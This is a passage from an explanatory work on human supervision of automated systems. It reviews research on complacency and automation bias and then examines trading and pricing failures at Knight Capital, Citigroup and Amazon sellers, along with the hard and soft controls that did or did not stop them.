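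### Whether rare checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki questioned whether the experiments had found complacency. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), they argued that a missed failure does not show that somebody was checking too little. A person with three tasks has to look away from each most of the time. If each fault is visible for 10 seconds and the person glances at the gauge every 40 seconds, they will catch only a quarter of the faults. But 40 seconds may still be the best interval if the other tasks are urgent and the gauge is nearly always normal.

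On this view, a researcher can call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal supervisor would, given the error rate and the harm a missed error would do. The researcher must therefore work out that ideal rate first. The original experiment did not work it out. It measured how many failures people caught, so we can only guess how often they checked.

The objection is right about what counts as proof, but it does not easily explain the gap between 33% and 82%. Both groups had the same three tasks. If the people using software whose reliability alternated had caught more failures only by neglecting their other tasks, their performance on those tasks should have suffered. A later version of the experiment, *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997), again found better monitoring when reliability varied and no evidence of this trade-off,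 so the people using software of constant reliability apparently had attention to spare.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a model to supply the missing standard. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so a researcher can compare a person's strategy with the best one. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. The model's best strategy is also the same whatever the automation's reliability, though Moray and Inagaki would presumably have people check a less reliable machine more often. Such a standard therefore depends heavily on how the researcher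 sets the penalties.

### A label or an explanation

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued more broadly that complacency is a folk model, a familiar idea that sounds like an explanation but explains little. They said that researchers who invoke complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things they can measure. They also said that no observation could prove the idea wrong, and that people stretch it to situations it wasn't designed for.

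An accident investigator may find that a crew missed a warning and conclude that the crew was complacent. If the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency, the conclusion adds nothing to the finding, and it may discourage the investigator from asking why the warning was so easy to miss. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers study what people do instead of inferring their states of mind.

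Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They mainly defended the three concepts in the paper's title, which Dekker and his co-authors had criticised on similar grounds. They argued that many experiments supported the concepts, and that researchers could measure them by observing behaviour, recording physiological signs and asking people. They also argued that the concepts could be distinguished from performance, since someone can have a high workload and still do the job well.

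The reply is convincing for workload, but less so for complacency, which researchers had often inferred from poor performance alone. The argument continued after Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model that explained complacency and automation bias by how people direct their attention. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) objected that models of this type are circular, because they explain a crew's losing track of the situation by its complacency, which is itself inferred from the crew's losing track. The psychologist John Flach had pointed out this problem some 15 years before the model appeared.

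*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured people's checking separately from whether they caught the aid's errors. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, they had to call up further information, and the computer recorded what they called up. This record showed how thoroughly each person checked even before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Most people checked less than they needed to. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least, but some who checked too little did not make that error.

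Dekker and Hollnagel could accept these findings without using the word "complacency", because the findings describe what people did. Their criticism is strongest when investigators use the word to close an accident inquiry. It does not refute the experimental finding that people with other work to do check a steady machine less and miss more of its failures.

### How much the machine does

People may also do worse because the machine does more of the job. Researchers call how much it does the degree of automation. A system with little automation might only collect and highlight information, a more automated one recommends an action, and a highly automated one carries the action out.

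*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they understood less of what was going on and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The problems increased most clearly where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

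This is a quantitative version of Bainbridge's argument. It also suggests to designers that a system that shows what is wrong and lets a person choose the response may preserve more of that person's ability to cope with a failure than a system that makes the choice itself. The drawback is slower or poorer performance when nothing fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported on licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the pattern that the meta-analysis predicted. Real operators know their plant well, work in crews and have procedures to follow, and simple laboratory tasks leave out most of this.

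Wickens and colleagues replied that year that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The degree of automation had made too little difference, and an experiment in which more automation brings no benefit is poorly suited to detecting its drawbacks. Licensed operators are also scarce, so studies of them are small and can easily miss a real effect.

The nuclear study is a good reason not to apply the laboratory figures directly to a control room. It is weaker evidence that professionals are immune, since the pilots and air traffic controllers in other studies were not. The trade-off is probably greatest where one busy person supervises a machine that chooses and acts, and smaller where a trained crew has time and a routine for checking.

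### What made people check more

Varying the machine's reliability worked best in the laboratory, but nobody is likely to make a working autopilot less reliable on purpose. A more practical idea is to let people experience failures during training. Bahner and colleagues told all their participants that the aid could be wrong, but only some of them saw it give wrong diagnoses while learning to use it. This group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not completely.

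Another remedy is to give people the job back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using the same three tasks as in 1993. After 40 minutes, when people were catching few failures, they returned the gauges to manual control for ten minutes and then automated them again. People caught significantly more failures afterwards. The experiment supports Bainbridge's advice that operators spend part of each shift at the manual controls, although she gave it mainly to preserve their skill. It does not show how long the benefit lasts beyond the session.

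In Skitka's experiment with pairs and individuals, teaching students about automation errors made them less likely to follow an aid's wrong advice. Students told that they *could* verify the advice followed it on an average of 3.84 of the six occasions when it was wrong. Those told that they *must* verify it followed it on 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, who also learned what omission and commission errors were and how to avoid them, still followed the wrong advice on 2.59 occasions, or 43% of the time. None of the instructions reduced omission errors.

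The difference between the two errors makes sense because a wrong recommendation gives people a chance to remember their training. When the aid fails to announce an event, they get no such cue, so to catch it they have to keep looking without being prompted.

Several simple remedies failed. Skitka showed half the students the word "Verify" on screen with every recommendation, and it made no difference, probably because people stop reading a message that is always there. Singh and colleagues moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where people were already looking for their manual work, but the misses continued. Adding a second crew member did not help either.

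Experiments have had mixed results on whether holding people accountable reduces their errors with automation. Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful. In a study of students, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer errors among those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

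*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in a simulation, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors, except when they were held accountable. Perhaps professional pilots already feel accountable for a flight, so an experimenter can add little to that feeling, whereas students in a laboratory start with nothing at stake. If so, making experienced workers sign for their checks will achieve less than the student results suggest.

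How well people check a machine also depends on how much work it takes to correct an error. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. Some only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to type in the correct value. This extra step made agreeing with the machine the easier option, and the second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI beforehand caught more errors than those who favoured it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

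Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. It implies that the user's attitude is at fault, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. The experiments partly support this. Students who underestimated their aid still followed it, and people who missed most failures while doing three tasks would probably have caught nearly all of them if they had been doing only one. An employer who wants better checking may achieve more by removing some of the supervisor's other work than by warning them again about trusting the machine.

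## Erroneous bulk orders: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

The remedies psychologists tested in the laboratory assume that a person has time to check the system's work. On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the US stockbroker Knight Capital traded shares almost 1,500 times a second for 45 minutes, too fast for anyone to check each trade. Nearly all of the trades were mistakes, and they cost the firm more than $460 million. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London had time to check an order for a basket of shares, but overrode all 711 warnings on the order screen with one click.

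### Parent orders and child orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the Knight case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time, for its customers and itself. Some of this trading went through an order router called SMARS, a program that decided where to send each order.

The router received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's system and split it into "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available at each exchange. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, the router might buy 600 on one exchange and 400 on another. It then had to stop, because any further child order would buy shares that no customer had asked for.

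Power Peg, an old function of the router, used a counter to add up the shares filled by the child orders, and stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody then tested whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing started Power Peg.

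### The eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The code was supposed to replace the older Power Peg function and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. Because a "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new function, reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server.

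The router ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing code in stages can reveal a fault if the first machines start using it before the others receive it. The exchange's programme had not yet begun, so the staged installation probably gave Knight no useful test.

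The same flag now had different effects on different servers. In the terms of the cockpit studies, the eighth server was in a different mode from the others, and Knight's staff did not know it.

Knight's staff received a clue before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading, and from about 8:01 a.m. these orders triggered automatic emails. An internal system sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees before the opening. Each one mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

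The SEC regarded the emails as an opportunity to find the fault before the market opened, and staff had almost an hour and a half to do so. But the clue is much easier to see in hindsight, because an employee who opened one of the emails would also have had to know that Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier, and to wonder why the router was still trying to use it.

The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Skitka's pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals did, but they were watching for rare events while doing other work. A second technician at Knight would have had a short task with a definite answer, which was to check whether all eight servers had the same code. A program could also have made that comparison.

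### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The faulty code processed 212 parent orders, all of them small. They resulted in over 4 million executions, meaning completed trades, in 154 stocks. The scale is easier to see as averages:

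| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 million executions ÷ 212 parent orders | about 18,900 executions per order |
| 4 million executions ÷ 45 minutes | about 89,000 per minute, or 1,480 per second |
| 397 million shares ÷ 4 million executions | about 100 shares per execution |
| $460 million loss ÷ 45 minutes | about $10.2 million per minute |

Knight's loss came from the positions it held after the trades, so the last figure does not mean that it lost $10.2 million in each minute of trading. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would later have to buy. It eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

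In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Some other investors who traded during those 45 minutes therefore got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

People could not have approved each trade in advance, because a person approving one trade a second, day and night, would have needed 46 days. They could have checked the installation beforehand, or watched the running total and disconnected the router once the total looked wrong.

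### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly.

The new code had made the flag safe on those seven servers. Once Knight removed it, incoming orders with the flag started Power Peg there as well. Going back to the previous version is a common response to trouble after an update, and it would have worked if the new code had been at fault.

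Bainbridge had warned that people who take over from a machine must diagnose the problem at the worst possible moment. The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have followed such guidance without diagnosing the problem or knowing what Power Peg was. Bainbridge's advice for plants that can be shut down simply and cheaply would go further and make the disconnection automatic. A broker that disconnects its router also stops serving customers whose orders are valid, but this would have cost Knight far less than $460 million.

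### The $2 million limit

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them examined orders before they reached the router, where the error arose. The 212 parent orders passed these checks because nothing was wrong with them.

The router's one relevant control capped how far an order's price could be from the current market price. The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, including these 212. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

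The unwanted trades went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account. But it had not connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so exceeding the limit did not stop the trading.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring program, PMON, displayed positions but not their limits, so a viewer had to know each limit to see that an account had exceeded it. PMON raised no automatic alerts and could not block orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures became inaccurate. The account collected positions from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

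A hard limit is a bound that software enforces without waiting for a person. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second:

| Hard limit on the unwanted positions | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| $2 million | about 1 second |
| $100 million | about 40 seconds |
| $1 billion | about 7 minutes |

Even the $1 billion limit would have prevented about 85% of the eventual position, so Knight did not need to set the limit precisely. However, a limit as low as $2 million might also have stopped the router on ordinary days.

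It would have been even better to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which the SEC gave as an example of a missing control. This comparison requires no judgement about how much money is too much, because any share bought beyond the size of the parent order is an error.

Knight already used this kind of automatic stop elsewhere. Certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

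### What the Market Access Rule required

US law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash in US share prices. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November 2011.

The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent two kinds of order from entering the market:

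- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- erroneous orders, including those with an unreasonable price or size and those that appear to be duplicates

In both cases the rule requires the control to reject the order. A screen on which somebody may notice a breach does not meet this requirement, because the order has already gone. The rule also covers errors that become visible only when orders over a short period are viewed together, which is important when each order looks normal by itself. The broker may choose the thresholds, provided they are "appropriate".

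The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, five months before the incident.

### How Knight's own reviews missed the gap

Knight's compliance department had assessed the controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. According to the SEC, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. This kind of review cannot identify missing controls. PMON, for example, worked as intended but was never meant to stop orders.

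The reviewers did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They also worked from an incomplete list. An early version left out a group that generated a large share of Knight's trading, and Knight was still adding important systems to the list in July 2012. Staff spent much of their effort correcting it before they could evaluate anything. They disagreed about whether some procedures required them to judge the controls or only to confirm that controls existed.

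Knight had already had an accident in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight sensibly limited the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added an item to a checklist. But it did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders without anything to stop them, although the accident had given it a reason to.

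The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls and procedures complied. The SEC found that the mistake was unintentional and that the chief executive had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight was complying, so they would probably have signed a correctly worded version too.

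Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced this as its first enforcement action under the rule, though WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that two exchanges had already brought their own cases. Knight had asked only whether its components worked, but an SEC enforcement official said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would then limit the harm.

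### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup's London trading company to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, a measure of share prices in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those prices. To offset part of this risk, a trader decided to sell $58 million of European shares. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in the markets, described what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024). The *Final Notice* (2024) from a second UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also describes it but deals more with how the company managed its risks.

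The trader could normally use either of two tools to work out such a basket, but one was unavailable. The other, the order screen, had one box for the trade's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. A unit of the European index was worth about $7,684, so this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times the intended $58 million.

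The trader checked the basket's size before continuing. A field on the screen normally showed the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected.

The trader compared the number they had in mind with the number they had just typed, and the two were almost certain to match. Several other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty similarly checked one estimated position against another made from the same data.

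### 711 warnings

Citigroup's order screen had two types of control. A hard block cancelled an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block displayed a warning, and the trader could still proceed. An approval prompt in an AI tool is a soft block, because the user can dismiss it and proceed.

At 8:56 a.m., the screen displayed 711 messages in a single window. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and reading them all would have meant going through 40 screenfuls. The list mixed 65 hard blocks with 646 soft warnings, and the window offered a choice between "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader did not have to scroll down before choosing, and chose to override.

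The warning about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful. But it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the value could not be found.

Many of the other messages warned that an order for an individual stock exceeded $50 million. In the basket the trader meant to sell, the average order would have been about $166,000. A trader who compared even a few of these warnings with that figure would have had good reason to cancel.

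A second, short window then appeared for final confirmation. It showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The long list is only a partial explanation. Both regulators criticised its poor design, but the trader also accepted the second window, which showed a single number over 3,000 times too large. By then the trader had already checked a figure that looked right and may have regarded the confirmation as a formality.

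### What the automatic controls stopped

The FCA traced the basket through Citigroup's systems. The values are approximate:

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on the order screen cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader stopped at the two windows | 0 | $0 |
| The trading system refused, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
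| Automatic controls suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket by value, and lower limits would have removed more. The main block cancelled any order of more than $2 billion in a single stock, a limit about 12,000 times the size of the average intended order. The average erroneous order was about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. Citigroup reduced the limit to $250 million three days later.

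The London desk also lacked a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup had given its New York desk one in May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have prevented the incident altogether. Citigroup had another hard block, which compared an order's size with the stock's usual daily volume, and it would also have stopped the entire basket if it had applied. It covered orders that went straight to an exchange, but not those that passed through Citigroup's trading algorithms first, as these did.

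Once trading began, another control suspended orders in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. The control suspended eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

Apart from these controls, the trader's choice of how to sell limited the damage most. The algorithm divided each order into small parts and spread them over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. In almost 14 minutes, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of what the trader had entered. Selling slowly was meant to get a better price, but it also gave somebody time to notice the error. Even so, the main index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first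 sales.

### Who noticed

The Citigroup team that monitored orders from the bank's own traders was on scheduled leave, and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader sent the basket. This desk, which normally monitored orders from outside clients, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all from the same trader, and did not pass them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about why the market was falling. They telephoned other desks and read the news to find the cause, although their own monitoring system was showing alerts for the orders that caused the fall.

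Another team watched for disorderly markets across the company, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that the trading system had suspended an order. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when they opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would earn Citigroup money if share prices rose. The report instead showed a position of $800 million in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10.

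Knight's senior staff had also seen an abnormal position on a screen, as soon as the market opened. But the Citigroup trader knew what the number should have been and had placed the order that changed it. Knight's staff were looking at an account that collected leftover positions from many sources, so they knew that something was wrong but not what to switch off.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early.

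### Warnings that are usually needless

Citigroup had earlier evidence of problems with its warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same type of desk dismissed one of these warning windows, which correctly stated that the system would apply a price limit to some orders. The mistake cost little. The trader explained that such windows appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In the same year, Citigroup's internal auditors found that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks, so they had no good way to tell whether the warnings were useful or whether traders just clicked through them.

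Suppose a trader sees 20 warnings a day, and one in 5,000 marks a serious error. The trader will see a serious one about once a year. Reading every warning carefully would take up much of the working day and, on nearly all days, achieve nothing. By Moray and Inagaki's reasoning about rare checking, a trader who skims may be making a reasonable choice, given the warnings the employer has provided. The crew of the Royal Majesty may have come to pay less attention to the letters SOL and DR in the same way.

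The FCA argues that soft blocks are still useful because a well-designed one makes a trader pause and review the order. Citigroup could have shown fewer messages, put the largest discrepancies first and separated the orders it had already cancelled from those that needed the trader's confirmation. These changes would probably help with ordinary mistakes, but the trader's response to the $196 billion confirmation is a good reason not to rely on them for the worst ones.

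### One firm without a gate, one with a gate that opened

Knight's router traded without human approval, while Citigroup's trader had to approve the basket twice. Both errors reached the market because neither firm had a hard limit at the point where the error was obvious.

Only the totals, 4 million trades at Knight and 349 orders at Citigroup, were obviously wrong. Knight's average trade was for about 100 shares and looked ordinary, and most of Citigroup's orders were within its hard limit for a single stock. Knight had a limit on the total but had not connected it to anything. Citigroup's limit on the total was soft and failed to display the number. Each firm already used a suitable automatic control in another part of its business, so neither cost nor technology can have been much of an obstacle.

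The partial controls helped limit Citigroup's loss to about a tenth of Knight's, even though Citigroup's erroneous basket was initially 67 times as large as Knight's final positions. Some of this was luck, such as the timing of the trader's decision to open a risk report.

Citigroup had also come close to repeating Knight's failure. In January 2021, it asked its technicians to switch off some checks in an order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off a check that blocked duplicate child orders. Nobody noticed until May 2021, when a client's order caused the router to send about 600 child orders a second to an exchange, and 1,066,493 in total before Citigroup cancelled the parent order. The exchange spotted the problem. Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because the alert was supposed to come from the check that was off.

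As this shows, a hard limit can fail silently, and people can also loosen one. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another Citigroup system changed a limit on trade size about 985 times without the approval that company policy required, because they did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but a limit that users can raise by themselves is closer to a soft block.

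A hard limit also cannot catch moderate errors, because it has to be high enough to allow the largest legitimate trade. After the incident, Citigroup gave its London desk a limit of $4 billion per basket. If a trader there entered a $58 million basket at 50 times its proper size, the total would be $2.9 billion, which is under the limit, so a person would still have to notice the error.

Regulators now expect both types of control, with the emphasis on hard ones. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. The guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It draws on a review that followed a crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues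 supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. In the US, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, still gives the Market Access Rule its own chapter in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which sets out what FINRA is examining.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup's payments business made a similar error in August 2020, when it sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of a $7.8 million interest payment. Some of the lenders refused to return their share, and in September 2022 an appeals court ruled that they must give back about $500 million, as described in Herrick's *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank N.A* (2022).

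In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) reports that an employee had to enter the payment by hand on a rarely used backup screen and did not delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field. A second person, assigned to check the payment, approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later.

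No money left the bank. A spokesperson said that a payment of that size could not have been made and that other controls would have stopped it (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). If so, this time Citigroup had a hard limit to back up the two people who missed the error.

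## Pricing errors: the $23.7 million book, the one-penny sale and the 2010 flash crash

Knight Capital lost its money because of a fault in its own software. Prices can also go badly wrong when every program works as its owner intended, if the programs base their prices on one another's. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' programs raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23,698,655.93.

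### Two sellers and a book about flies

*The Making of a Fly*, by Peter Lawrence, is a 1992 reference work on how fruit flies develop. It was out of print by 2011, when a member of Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon for a spare copy. The page listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) gives the other's price as $2,198,177.95.

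The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses. Eisen reloaded the page over the following days, compared the prices and found that each seller was following a fixed rule. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One round of these two changes therefore multiplied the price by

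0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429

This is a rise of about 27% a day, enough to double a price roughly every three days. Ten rounds multiply it by 1.268429¹⁰, or about 10.78:

| Rounds | bordeebook's price, calculated | What Eisen saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,198,178 | the first day's price |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 5 | $7,217,614 | no price given |
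| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93, the peak on 18 April |

The calculation overshoots the peak by $41, probably because Eisen rounded the multipliers.

Each rule made sense by itself. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin, asking $9.98 if bordeebook asked $10.00. Bordeebook's reason for charging more is less obvious, but Eisen's preferred explanation is that it did not have the book. It had far more positive customer feedback than most sellers, so some buyers might pay it extra, and it could then buy profnath's copy and send it on. Its price had to exceed profnath's by enough to make this worthwhile.

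If one seller sets its price at *a* times its rival's, and the rival sets its own at *b* times the first seller's, each round of changes multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*. Prices rise without limit if *a* × *b* is above 1, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and fall towards zero if it is below 1. For example, if each seller undercuts the other by 1%, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and a $20 book reaches one cent after about 378 rounds. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) reports that Amazon's documentation allowed sellers to change a price every 20 minutes. At that pace, the fall would take a little over five days.

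The climb ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's rule then set its own price at $134.97. Somebody had evidently looked at the listing and must also have changed profnath's rule, or the climb would have begun again the next day. At one round of repricing a day, the price would take about 51 days to rise from $134.97 to the peak. If the climb had started at $134.97, the price would have passed $10,000 about three weeks before anyone in Eisen's laboratory saw the listing.

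Anyone who saw the price would have known it was wrong, but one of the sellers had received more than 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year and could hardly check every listing daily. Eisen points out that neither program had a "sanity check". A maximum price of $500 would have stopped the same climb on the sixth day. The mistake was nearly harmless because buyers could see the price before paying and had 15 cheap used copies to choose from.

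### An hour of one-penny prices

Prices that are too low do more damage, because buyers accept them. On 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., thousands of products appeared on Amazon's UK site for as little as a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts prices to keep them competitive, made by a company in Derry, Northern Ireland. Channel 4 News reported in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) that the company advertised the tool as "risk free and safe in every way".

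The cause is less clear than for the fly book. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop that repriced goods down to a penny. In a statement printed by the trade site ChannelX, the company's chief executive said only that a problem had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. Ordinary undercutting between sellers is unlikely to be the cause. With one change every 20 minutes, a seller could change a price about three times in the hour, so a £20 item would have had to lose over 90% of its price each time to reach a penny. If there was a loop, it probably ran inside the company's own software before the prices reached Amazon.

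Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned of the fault when a competitor phoned to ask if he knew all his listings were priced at a penny. He had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. PYMNTS's *UK Amazon Glitch Prices Thousands Of Items At One Penny* quotes his estimate that they could cost him more than £100,000, or about £60 an order. The company corrected new prices within about an hour of the first report but took a few more hours to restore old ones.

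Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases and said it would review those it had already processed, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). The repricing company assured sellers that Amazon would not penalise their accounts (Bold, 2014). But an order can be cancelled only before the goods ship, and EcommerceBytes's *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that sellers bore the loss on goods that had already gone out. One video-game retailer told Channel 4 News that his company had shipped goods worth £10,990.78.

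Some of these sellers had automated shipping as well as pricing, with Amazon's warehouses packing and sending their goods. Practical Ecommerce noted that such sellers do not necessarily see their orders, and had heard that priority orders went out while Amazon cancelled many others. A seller who packed parcels by hand would have had a chance to notice that a board game was selling for a penny. Nobody had designed packing as a check on prices, so a seller who handed it to Amazon might not have realised they were losing one.

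Amazon would have prevented these sales if it had enforced a minimum price on the prices it received. A minimum set only in the repricing tool gives much weaker protection, because the tool itself failed.

### How common automatic repricing is

Chen and colleagues made one of the first systematic measurements of automated pricing. They recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015. They could not see which sellers used software, so they looked for prices that moved in step with the lowest price, the second-lowest or Amazon's own. To reduce chance matches, they counted a seller only if it had changed its price for a product at least 20 times.

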